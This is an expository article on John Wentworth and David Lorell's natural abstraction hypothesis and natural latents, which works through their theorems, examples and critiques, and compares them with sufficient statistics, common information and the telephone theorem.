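# Natural abstractions compared with sufficient statistics, the information bottleneck, renormalization and causal abstraction

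## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the charge that it restates older ideas

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world allows compact summaries and that many different cognitive systems, whether people, animals or machine-learning models, learn roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want), has worked on the hypothesis since about 2020, lately with David Lorell. They call the mathematical form of these summaries "natural latents". Few people work on the hypothesis. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Many more people have worked on summaries in general. Statisticians, information theorists, physicists and causal modellers all have theories of what to keep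 and what to discard, some of them decades older, and critics have charged that natural latents restate a good part of these theories.

### What the parts of a gear have in common

A gear turning in a machine contains an enormous number of atoms, each with its own position and velocity, but almost none of that detail helps predict what the gear will do next. The rotation speed does help, and it is easy to find from any small patch of metal by averaging the velocities of the patch's atoms and dividing by its distance from the axle. A patch 2 cm from the axle that moves at 10 cm per second gives 5 radians per second, and so does a patch on the opposite side, 4 cm out, that moves at 20 cm per second. The thermal jitter of a single atom, by contrast, cannot be found by examining a distant patch. The example is Wentworth's, and *Natural Abstractions*, a long critical summary of his work by Lawrence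 Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), uses it throughout.

Wentworth stated the hypothesis himself in May 2022, on AXRP's episode *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He said that many kinds of agents in our world converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones humans use, and that they mostly come from information that stays relevant at a distance. He argues for this partly from how fast children learn words. A baby who has seen one or two apples can pick out other apples. Wentworth roughly estimates that a learner with no prior idea of what counts as a concept, choosing among every possible yes-or-no rule for a one-megabyte image, would need two to the power of a million labelled examples. So the baby must already have a short list of candidate concepts when it learns the word, and other speakers must have nearly the same list.

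### Entropy, mutual information and latents

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because you can usually guess the outcome, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$, is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, or the uncertainty about it, and $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once you know $X$. Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin and sends the result to Bob down a line that flips one message in ten. The message Bob receives has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows the toss still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about that message, because the line may have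 flipped it. The toss and the message therefore share 0.531 bits, just over half of the 1 bit Alice sent. *two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post that connects natural latents to information theory from the 1970s, works through the same case.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of them no longer helps you predict the other. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. You draw one without looking and toss it twice. If the first toss lands heads, the chance that the second does too rises from 50% to 82%, and the mutual information between the tosses is about 0.32 bits. If you then see that you drew the coin that favors heads, the chance of a second head is 90% whatever the first toss was. Once you know which coin you drew, the mutual information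 between the tosses is zero.

The identity of the coin is a latent here, meaning a variable that a model adds to explain the observables (the two tosses) and that nobody need observe directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes the same point with a die of unknown bias. The coin fully explains the correlation between the tosses, but one toss gives only limited information about the coin. After a single head you would put 90% on the heads-heavy coin, and 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty would remain. A hundred tosses would leave almost no doubt. The gear's rotation speed is like the coin after a hundred tosses. You can work it out from any decent-sized patch, and once you know it, the remaining motions of distant patches are roughly independent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural when, at least approximately, the observables are independent given the latent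 (mediation) and each observable alone is enough to work out the latent (redundancy).

### Two hypotheses that are easy to run together

Chan, Lang and Jenner's most useful contribution was to split the hypothesis in two. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems converge on similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is the mathematical claim that those abstractions are functions of information repeated in many parts of a system. They then divided the whole hypothesis into nine subclaims, with one for background and four for each half.

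- 0: Our universe allows good abstractions at all. Some version of this is uncontentious.
- 1a: Most cognitive systems learn subsets of one fairly small body of information. Some track the gear's speed and some its temperature, but none tracks a given atom.
- 1b: The abstractions in use are roughly discrete. Minds use speed and temperature, and leave alone the endless weighted mixtures of the two.
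- 1c: General-purpose systems can learn all of them. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but picks one up from a few examples.
- 1d: Humans and machine-learning models both use them.
- 2a: Natural abstractions are functions of redundantly encoded information.
- 2b: Either of two constructions makes "redundant" precise. One redraws the variables over and over, each time conditional on the rest, and keeps whatever survives. The other takes the smallest latent that makes the variables independent. Wentworth told the three that he was less confident of this subclaim than of most of the others.
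- 2c: Most information in our universe is not redundant.
- 2d: The reason is that interactions are local, and noise and chaos wipe out most of what travels.

Either half could be true without the other. Two people might share a concept because they have the same kind of brain or went to the same school, not because of any redundancy in the world. Gears and gases might also contain redundant information that a mind with unusual needs ignores. Subclaim 2a holds in only one direction, since a function of redundant information need not be a natural concept. For example, three times the rotation speed plus twice the temperature can be measured from any patch of the gear, so it is a function of redundant information, but nobody thinks it is a natural concept.

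The two halves of the natural abstraction hypothesis have different origins, so the charge of restatement applies to them differently. The older mathematics of summaries bears mainly on the redundant information hypothesis. Even proof that every theorem about natural latents was fifty years old would not affect the universality hypothesis. Wentworth has acknowledged that the early theorems did not address universality either. When the AXRP interviewer asked which agents were supposed to converge, he answered that the mathematics did not yet address the question.

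### The complaint of 2023 and Wentworth's reply

Chan, Lang and Jenner ended their article with complaints about method: too little precision, too few experiments, and "little engagement with existing work". The imprecision had already led to a mistake. Wentworth had told them that a proof sketch in his main post on redundant information was incorrect and that the theorem might be false. He had written in that post that he would skip the subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later", but no mathematician had done so.

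They made the fairly modest point that many people had thought about similar concepts, and that Wentworth would benefit from using those people's ideas and evidence. They also borrowed Jacob Steinhardt's argument that authors should state which parts of their work are new and which reframe something known, because other people use this information to decide what to read.

Their survey of related work lists the fields they had in mind. For the redundant information hypothesis, they named the information bottleneck (a method for compressing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another) and judged its deterministic version "quite similar in motivation". They also named disentangled representation learning, which looks for separate internal variables for separate features of the world. They noted that the redrawing procedure in subclaim 2b is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard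 statistical algorithm, and that Wentworth had already made the connection. They also listed partial information decomposition, which divides what two sources reveal about a target into parts that are shared, unique to one source, or available only from both together. Wentworth told them it was no use to him because it deals with small systems. For the universality hypothesis, they listed work on whether separately trained neural networks learn the same features, comparisons of brains across species, basic-level categories in psychology, and the philosophical debate about natural kinds.

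That survey surprisingly omits common information, the causal states of computational mechanics, renormalization and causal abstraction, which are among the most likely places to find a natural latent under another name. So in 2023 nobody had really made the strong form of the charge, that the objects or the theorems are old. Making it requires comparing definitions directly, as *two classical answers to what do two variables share* does for common information, where exact mediation is the same constraint that Aaron Wyner imposed in 1975.

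In the comments under the article, Wentworth agreed that the theory ignored how minds encode their abstractions and that the theorems relied on infinite limits, and he admitted he had been overexcited when he called one claim basically proven. On precision, he argued that formality helps only when it is the right formality, and that until he knew how to handle finite approximations he preferred to sketch proofs at the level of precision he expected to survive. He also argued that academia rewards work that is easy to defend, so researchers add ad hoc formal assumptions to get a complete proof and run experiments for show, whereas he was trying to find the right pieces quickly. One of the three critics answered that these incentives are real, but that more precision would get him to useful true results sooner. Wentworth acknowledged that the finite case had been harder than he expected.

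He answered the article almost heading by heading but did not respond to the section on existing work. The argument about incentives could be extended to cover it, since many citations are included to protect a paper from criticism. A critic might doubt that the argument extends that far, because a theorem proved in 1973 is still true, and a researcher in a hurry has more reason than most to look for it.

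Wentworth does read the literature. Before the 2023 article he had written *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a close review of a paper by Beckers and Halpern on when a coarse causal model is a faithful abstraction of a detailed one. He argued that one of their conjectures was probably false, withdrew his first counterexample when it failed, and posted another. But in the main paper, two and a half years after the complaint, Wentworth and Lorell cited only five works: Quine on rival theories that make identical predictions, Pearl's textbook on causality, and three items on neural networks. None concerns sufficient statistics, the information bottleneck, common information or causal abstraction. They tell readers that redundancy is "probably less familiar", although Gács and Körner had studied variables that two people can each compute from their own observations in a 1973 paper. The critics'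 narrow complaint, that a reader cannot tell from Wentworth's writing which parts are new, was right in 2023, and the 2025 paper did little to answer it.

Reinvention is common in this area, so it is less clear how much to hold this against him. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) identifies at least four early works that arrived at common-information structures independently: those of Shannon, Gács and Körner, Aumann, and Hexner and Ho. A sympathetic reader might take this as a small case of different minds converging on the same concept.

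### Three questions for each older theory

Leaving out citations is discourteous and inefficient, but whether the ideas are old is a mathematical matter. For each older theory, it depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Does it define the same object? This one is nearly mechanical. Take a joint distribution, find the variable that each theory picks out, and check whether each variable determines the other. The bag of two coins already separates some candidates. A definition that asks only for a latent that makes the tosses independent will accept the identity of the coin. A definition that also asks for the latent to be readable from every single toss will reject it.

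2. Does it already contain the theorem? Two theories can share a definition when only one of them has the result. Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is, roughly, that any latent which makes the observables independent must include whatever each observable reveals on its own, with a bound on the error when the conditions hold only approximately. An older literature might have all of this, or the exact version without the error bounds, or the ingredients and no sign that anyone combined them.

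3. Do any of its results concern two different minds? Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the observables but may explain them with quite different latents, and ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's. Most older theories have one distribution and no Bob. A theory of the best summary of some data for some purpose gives agreement between two minds only if they have the same data and the same purpose and both actually find the best summary. Wentworth and Lorell assume a good deal too, since their agents must already agree on the predictions and on how to divide the world into observables.

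## Natural latents: definitions, theorems and a worked example

Wentworth and Lorell use two theorems, both with short proofs, to show when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's. Suppose they study two patches of the gear, and Alice explains what she sees by the rotation speed, while Bob explains it in a way she can't inspect.

### The two conditions and their errors

The observables are $X_1$ and $X_2$, Alice's latent is $\Lambda_A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda_B$. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, any rule that gives probabilities for the values of $\Lambda$ given the observables counts as a latent, even if nothing in the world corresponds to it.

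Alice and Bob assign the same joint distribution to $X_1$ and $X_2$, though they may disagree about everything else, and each agent's latent has to satisfy mediation:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Most real latents satisfy this only roughly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits you spend if you encode data using the wrong distribution. Here the wrong distribution is the one that treats $X_1$ and $X_2$ as independent given $\Lambda$, and the divergence works out to be the mutual information that remains between them once you know $\Lambda$:

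$$\epsilon_{med} = I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Exact redundancy means that there are functions with $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. In the approximate case some uncertainty about the latent may remain, up to a limit:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon_{red}, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon_{red}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the color of a bicycle in a photograph, which you can recover from any small patch of the bicycle.

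Either condition is trivial to meet alone, but meeting both at once is difficult. $X_1$ is a perfect mediator, because once you know $X_1$, learning $X_2$ adds no information about it. A constant is perfectly redundant, because you always know its value.

### Theorem 1: a mediator determines anything redundant

Let $\Lambda$ be any latent that satisfies mediation and $\Lambda'$ any latent that satisfies redundancy. Then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. In the exact case the proof takes one line:

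$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(\Lambda'; \Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(f_1(X_1); f_2(X_2) \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0.$$

The first step holds because a variable's entropy is its mutual information with itself. By redundancy, one copy of $\Lambda'$ can be written as a function of $X_1$ and the other as a function of $X_2$. These functions can't share more information than $X_1$ and $X_2$ do, which gives the inequality. Mediation makes the right-hand side zero, so no uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ remains once you know $\Lambda$.

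*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to the only pipe between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If the same information appears at both ends, it must have gone through the pipe, so it could have been read there.

With errors, the argument needs two steps. Splitting the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ into the part that $X_1$ removes and the part it leaves gives

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1).$$

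Then, since adding $X_2$ can only increase what you know about $X_1$,

$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda, X_2) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

Put together,

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell derive the same bound by manipulating diagrams of conditional independence. The bound holds for errors of any size but is informative only when they are small.

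### Smallest, largest and unique

A natural latent satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions. Since it is redundant, Theorem 1 implies that every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant latent, because as a mediator it determines every other redundant latent.

The temperature of the gas in a sealed box is a natural latent for two separated chunks of that gas. Whether the gas is above 50°C is redundant, since you can determine it from either chunk alone, and you can compute it from the temperature. A complete record of the motion of all the gas between the chunks is a mediator, and you can compute the temperature from that record.

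Two natural latents determine each other, so they can differ only in labeling, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. When the conditions hold approximately, knowing one natural latent leaves at most $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about the other.

### Theorem 2: only a natural latent guarantees translation

Alice wants $\Lambda_A$ to be a function of any mediating latent $\Lambda_B$ that Bob might use. This holds by Theorem 1 if $\Lambda_A$ is natural.

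The converse is more surprising, and its proof is even shorter. Bob is allowed to choose $\Lambda_B = X_1$, although it would be odd to explain the second patch of the gear by an atom-by-atom record of the first. If Alice's guarantee holds for this choice, then $\Lambda_A$ must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also choose $X_2$, so $\Lambda_A$ must be a function of $X_2$ as well. $\Lambda_A$ therefore satisfies redundancy, and it mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

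The same argument works when errors are allowed. If Alice wants at most $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty about her latent to remain for every possible Bob, her redundancy error can't exceed $\epsilon$.

Alice's latent does not have to satisfy mediation to be translatable. Redundancy on her side is enough to make $\Lambda_A$ a function of $\Lambda_B$, and even a constant latent translates perfectly into any model. Mediation makes the latent worth translating because it rules out latents that omit part of what the observables share.

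The "only" in the theorem also depends on assuming no extra limits on Bob. Wentworth and Lorell say their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints". If Alice knew that Bob had too little memory to store a whole patch of gear, she might be able to get her guarantee with a latent that isn't natural.

A more awkward limitation is that the theorems tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy but assume that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the distribution of the observables. Two agents who learned from finite data almost never will. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, which has an earlier form of the argument, acknowledges that seemingly small differences in the predictions can sometimes produce large failures. It replies that Alice and Bob could settle such differences by experiment, since they expect different results. That is fair in principle, but settling a difference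 about a one-in-a-billion event would take a long time.

### Two batches of 1,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, meaning she records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the two batches.

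The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once you know it. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant. The first batch determines it, and you can usually guess it from the second unless the coin is close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is in real doubt for roughly 6% of the possible biases, with about 1 bit of uncertainty for each. That suggests an error of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

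By Theorem 1, the bias determines the median to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate tightens this bound to 0.058 bits, since one of them is zero. The actual error is smaller still, about 0.041 bits, because someone who knows the bias is unsure only of how the first batch fell, whereas someone who has only the second batch is also unsure of the bias. Knowing the bias therefore narrows the range of uncertainty by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

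But neither the bias nor the median is a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. The exact bias accounts for all of it, but it has infinitely many digits, and no finite number of flips can determine them all. Rounding the bias is a compromise. In the table below, the value 0.058 comes from Wentworth and Lorell, and the other nonzero finite values come from a normal approximation.

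| Latent | Bits the batches still share once you know it | Bits of it unknown given batch 1 | Bits of it unknown given batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Median of batch 1 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.058 |
| Bias, rounded down to a tenth | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Number of heads in batch 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Exact bias | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Finer rounding lowers the mediation error but raises the redundancy errors. With equal rounding steps, the smallest total error is about 1.6 bits, and more flips don't reduce it. With a million flips in each batch, the two batches would share nearly 9 bits, but the best rounding would still leave about 1.6 bits of error, because one batch always leaves the last digit partly uncertain. So a coin's bias is "approximately natural" only in the sense that the error is small compared with the information the batches share.

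The earlier example with a bag of two coins works much better. Its latent has only two possible values, and after a batch of 100 tosses, less than $10^{-22}$ bits of uncertainty remain about which coin you drew.

How you group the flips matters too. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier posts used a weaker form of redundancy, in which all the observables but one must give roughly the same information about the latent as the full set. For a die rolled 1,000 times, any 999 rolls are enough. But the error bound then grows with the number of observables, so they usually treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another, and require the latent to be recoverable from either half.

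### When a natural latent exists

Many pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. Redundancy requires that $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ every time, which is a deterministic constraint between the observables. Mediation then requires that the observables be independent once you know the value on which both functions agree. An exact natural latent exists if and only if some constraint like this accounts for all the dependence. (The variable that both sides can compute is the one Gács and Körner studied.)

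You can picture a natural latent as the block label in a table of joint probabilities that sorts into blocks. Each value of $X_1$ or $X_2$ belongs to one block, and within a block the two variables are independent. For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be strings of 20 random bits whose first 10 bits always match and whose last 10 are unrelated. The shared first half is an exact natural latent.

The noisy line that carries Alice's coin toss to Bob has no exact natural latent. All four combinations of sent and received bit are possible, so there is only one block, and Alice and Bob can both compute only a constant with certainty, which leaves all 0.531 shared bits unexplained. If the line flipped only one message in a million, there would still be no exact natural latent, but the toss itself would be within about 0.00002 bits of being one. This is why nearly all the useful cases are approximate.

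Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is an ideal gas at equilibrium in a closed container, whose temperature you don't yet know. The approximate constraint holds because you can determine the temperature to about one part in a billion from a chunk of $10^{18}$ atoms, and any other chunk of that size will give almost exactly the same value. Approximate mediation holds because collisions are chaotic. Once you know the temperature, you can learn practically nothing from the detailed state of one chunk about a chunk some distance away.

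Wentworth and Lorell leave the argument informal, but rough numbers are easy to add. If you initially know only that the gas is between 280 and 300 kelvin, two such chunks share about 24 bits of information, and rounding the temperature suitably leaves a total error of about 1.5 bits. The last digit is unreliable, as it was for the coin, but the gas has many more reliable digits before it.

One objection to the gas example is that the independence is partly relative to the observer. If the container began with a warm side and a cold side, the laws of motion preserve traces of that start in the exact positions and velocities, and a being with unlimited computing power could use one chunk to learn more about another than its temperature. The theorems still hold, because they apply to whatever distribution Alice and Bob share, but the objection does mean that the temperature is natural for observers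 who can't do that calculation.

Quantities that change slowly or not at all give another family of examples. If you shake a sealed jar of marbles for long enough, the only thing you can learn about the current arrangement from the starting one is how many marbles there are. This number is a natural latent for the arrangements at the two times.

### Deterministic and stochastic latents

Everything so far concerns what Wentworth and Lorell call deterministic natural latents, where an observable must (nearly) fix the latent's value. Their earlier work used a weaker condition, which defines stochastic natural latents:

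$$I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) \le \epsilon, \qquad I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) \le \epsilon.$$

Once you know one observable, the other must add almost nothing to what you know about the latent, though you may still be quite unsure what the latent is. A reader's comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a room whose temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Given the temperature, knowing one doesn't help you predict the other, and once you have looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. You still don't know the temperature, only whether it is above or below the point at which the mirror fogs. That coarser variable is the deterministic latent. The example works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperature as the fog.

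The exact bias of Carol's coin has infinite error under the deterministic condition, but each of its errors under the weaker stochastic condition is only half a bit.

The drawback of stochastic latents is that they can contain irrelevant information. If Alice adds the result of an unrelated coin toss to a stochastic natural latent, it still meets every condition, but Bob cannot know the result of her private toss. So Alice can guarantee only that her latent is a function of Bob's plus some independent noise. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* adds that the proof then needs a further assumption, for instance that the two latents are independent given the data. Wentworth and Lorell later called their paper based on stochastic latents "mediocre", mainly because of this caveat.

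*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a method for finding stochastic latents. It redraws each observable once, conditional on the others, and uses the full set of redrawn values as the latent. If any natural latent exists over three or more observables, the redrawn one is not too much worse, with an error of at most $9\epsilon_{med} + 7\epsilon_{red}$. In a test with 24 noisy readings of a single quantity, the redundancy error was 2.14 bits for the quantity itself and 2.13 bits for the redrawn latent. A large error in the redrawn latent rules out any very good natural latent for the system.

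### The proof that failed and the one that replaced it

In the exact case, you can search for stochastic latents and then convert them to deterministic ones, because the block label is always available. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the conversion also works in the approximate case, with errors that grow by no more than a small factor.

They announced their own proof four months later, on August 22. The proof first redrew the latent from one observable alone, which makes one of the redundancy conditions hold exactly. It then improved the latent until no error could be reduced without increasing another, and merged any values of the latent that implied the same distribution for an observable. The merged latent was deterministic, with errors at most nine times the original errors.

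Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty themselves, but when the proof appeared they decided to work through it and tighten the bound. They report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that after about 20 hours they found the redrawing step was wrong, because it relied on an approximation that fails when two small probabilities differ by a large ratio. With Lorell's help, they built cases in which the error grew without limit. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair the step and withdrew the proof. Their September 2025 paper was unaffected because it assumes deterministic redundancy.

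The conjecture still looked true. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for distributions where the best deterministic latent is much worse than the best stochastic one. The largest ratio of total errors they found was about 1.82 for observables with two values each and about 1.79 for observables with three. They came close to a proof for two-valued observables whose values are equally likely, but had no promising approach to the general case. In January 2026 they guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

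Seven months later, on August 11, 2026, Lorell posted a proof that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most $C$ times that of the best stochastic latent, where $C$ is the same for every distribution. The proof took about a month of work with language models and is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It gave $C = 1771$, and others working with AI soon brought this down to 698 and then 96. The best possible constant is at least 1.948, and Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5.

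The theorem has to be about the total of the mediation and redundancy errors. If the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, its redundancy error can be larger by an arbitrary amount. This is because a stochastic latent can randomly reveal either a lot or nothing, which a deterministic latent can't do.

The theorem shows that a stochastic latent with a small error guarantees a deterministic one with a small error, but its constant of 96 is too large to be much use in practice. A total stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic latent with an error below 1 bit. For Carol's coin, the total stochastic error is about 1 bit, so the bound on the deterministic error is about 96 bits, while rounding the bias gives an error of only 1.6 bits.

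## Minimal sufficient statistics and the telephone theorem

Carol can discard the order of her first 1,000 flips, keep only the number of heads, and predict the second batch just as well. Statisticians call a summary like this a sufficient statistic. Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in the early 1920s, about 25 years before information theory. It provides most of what the exact theory of natural latents needs.

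### From Fisher's summary to Wentworth's minimal map

A statistic is any function of the data. Fisher called a statistic $T(X)$ sufficient for an unknown parameter $\theta$ if, once you know $T(X)$, the distribution of the full data no longer depends on $\theta$. *Sufficient statistic paradox* (2020) gives coin flips as an example. If three flips produced two heads, the order was HHT, HTH or THH, and each has a probability of one third whatever the coin's bias, so the order can't help you estimate the bias. For 1,000 flips, recording the number of heads takes about 10 bits instead of the 1,000 needed for the full sequence.

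A sufficient statistic doesn't have to be short. The full record is sufficient, and so is a pair of counts, one for the first 500 flips and one for the last 500. In 1950 Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé described the minimal sufficient statistic, which you can calculate from any other sufficient statistic. The pair isn't minimal because you can't recover the two counts from their total, which is also sufficient.

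Natural latents involve two observables and no parameter, but the definition still works if a second observable $Y$ takes the place of $\theta$. James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2022), in *Trimming the Independent Fat*, call a function $f(X)$ sufficient for $Y$ if $I(X;Y \mid f(X)) = 0$, and minimal if it also has the lowest possible entropy. To construct the minimal one, send each value of $X$ to the prediction it gives for $Y$,

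$$x \mapsto P(Y \mid X = x),$$

and merge all the values that give the same prediction. The result is sufficient, because it preserves every prediction. It is also minimal. If some other sufficient statistic merges $x$ and $x'$, both values must give the same prediction for $Y$, so this construction merges them too.

Wentworth reached the same construction by thinking about maps. A database of street photographs of New York contains far more information than a street map. He asked for the smallest summary of the photographs that loses nothing relevant to a given question, such as whether Times Square is more than a mile from the Metropolitan Museum. His "minimal map" theorem shows that this summary is the probability of a yes given the photographs. For a yes-or-no question, that probability determines the whole distribution $P(Y \mid X = x)$, so the minimal map is the minimal sufficient statistic.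 Wentworth used a textbook inequality in the proof and named sufficient statistics as the natural next step.

One reader objected that the probability also depends on what you believed before you saw the photographs, and Wentworth agreed. But unless you were already certain of the answer, a different starting belief changes the probabilities without changing which sets of photographs give the same probability, so the summary is the same up to relabeling.

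### When two observables have the same minimal statistic

Let $T_1$ be the minimal sufficient statistic of $X_1$ for $X_2$, and let $T_2$ be the minimal sufficient statistic of $X_2$ for $X_1$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have an exact natural latent if and only if $T_1$ and $T_2$ determine each other. Either one is then the natural latent.

To prove this, first suppose that $T_1$ and $T_2$ determine each other. Then you can compute $T_1$ from either $X_1$ or $X_2$, so it satisfies redundancy. It also satisfies mediation, because sufficiency means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $T_1$. So $T_1$ is a natural latent.

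Now suppose instead that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ is a natural latent. Mediation makes $f_1(X_1)$ sufficient for $X_2$, so $T_1$ is a function of $\Lambda$. $\Lambda$ is also a function of $T_1$, because given $X_1 = x$, $X_2$ can only take values with $f_2(X_2) = f_1(x)$, and so the prediction for $X_2$ determines $\Lambda$. So $\Lambda$ and $T_1$ determine each other, and swapping the observables proves the same for $T_2$.

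So we can write the deterministic constraint in Wentworth and Lorell's condition for an exact natural latent in terms of Lehmann and Scheffé's concept of minimal sufficiency.

Even when $T_1$ and $T_2$ differ, you can replace both observables at once without losing any of the information they share. James and colleagues prove that

$$I(T_1; T_2) = I(X_1; X_2).$$

They apply this mainly to time series, where the minimal statistic of the past for the future has the name "causal state".

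Sufficiency also gives a quick way to measure how far $T_1$ is from being a natural latent. It mediates exactly and $X_1$ determines it, so the only possible error is the uncertainty that remains when you have just $X_2$:

$$H(T_1 \mid X_2) = H(T_1) - I(X_1; X_2).$$

For the line that flips one message in ten, $T_1$ is the toss, $T_2$ is the received message, and the error is $1 - 0.531 = 0.469$ bits. For Carol's two batches, $T_1$ is the number of heads in the first batch, and its 10 bits of entropy minus the 3.9 shared bits give the 6.1 bits in the earlier table. For the two 20-bit strings whose first ten bits always match, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are both the shared half, and the error is zero.

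### What the older theory leaves out

A small change in the distribution can greatly change the minimal sufficient statistic. Suppose that each of the last ten bits in those strings now matches with probability 50.1% instead of 50%. Every value of $X_1$ then gives a slightly different prediction for $X_2$, so the minimal statistic grows from ten bits to all twenty. Its error as a latent rises from zero to about 10 bits, but the shared first half is still a natural latent to within about 0.00003 bits. Exact sufficiency requires you to keep all relevant information, however slight, while Wentworth and Lorell's error terms let you discard slight information and bound the resulting error.

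Lehmann and Scheffé's idea of minimality is also narrower, because they compare a statistic only with other functions of the same data. The bias of Carol's coin isn't a function of her flips, and although it mediates between the batches, it doesn't determine the number of heads in either. Sufficiency alone doesn't guarantee that a statistic is a function of every mediator, but by Theorem 1 a natural latent is, even when the mediators include hidden quantities that Bob has invented.

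It does imply that if Alice and Bob both observe $X_1$, make the same predictions about $X_2$, and discard everything they can without hurting those predictions, they will end up with the same summary. But if Alice observes $X_1$ and Bob observes $X_2$, they will end up with $T_1$ and $T_2$, which match only when an exact natural latent exists.

In both theories, two summaries count as the same if they differ only by relabeling, which is a weak requirement. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling that is easy to compute but infeasible to undo. If Alice stored her summary in scrambled form, it would still be the same as Bob's by any measure in bits, but in practice Bob couldn't read it.

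### The telephone theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth's best-known early result, uses minimal sufficient statistics to describe what information survives over long distances. In the game of telephone, people whisper a message down a line, and small errors build up until the words are unrecognizable, though the message's length may survive. The theorem applies the same idea to physical systems. To measure a toaster's temperature from across the room, you need information that has passed through many layers of air. Call the toaster $M_0$ and the successive layers $M_1, M_2, \ldots$. They form a Markov chain, so once you know one layer, the earlier ones can't help you predict the later ones.

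According to the theorem, each layer has a summary $f_n(M_n)$ that contains everything the layer reveals about $M_0$, and these summaries converge as $n$ grows. Wentworth describes this as information being either completely lost or perfectly conserved, carried by a quantity that stays the same from one layer to the next.

The proof takes $f_n(M_n)$ to be the minimal sufficient statistic of $M_n$ for $M_0$, which is the prediction $P(M_0 \mid M_n)$. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, a later layer can't have more information about $M_0$ than an earlier one. So $I(M_0; M_n)$ never rises. It can't fall below zero either, so if it starts out finite it must approach a limit. For any later layer $M_m$, the chain property gives

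$$I(M_0; M_n) - I(M_0; M_m) = I(M_0; M_n \mid M_m).$$

Far down the chain, the left-hand side is close to zero. The right-hand side is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions $P(M_0 \mid M_n)$ and $P(M_0 \mid M_m)$, so these predictions must be nearly the same.

Each of these steps is in the textbooks, and probabilists have an even shorter proof. The predictions form a reverse martingale, and a convergence theorem that has been standard since the 1950s shows that any such sequence converges. Wentworth's contribution was to treat the layers as nested boundaries in a causal model of the physical world, and to propose that human concepts are summaries of the information that gets through them.

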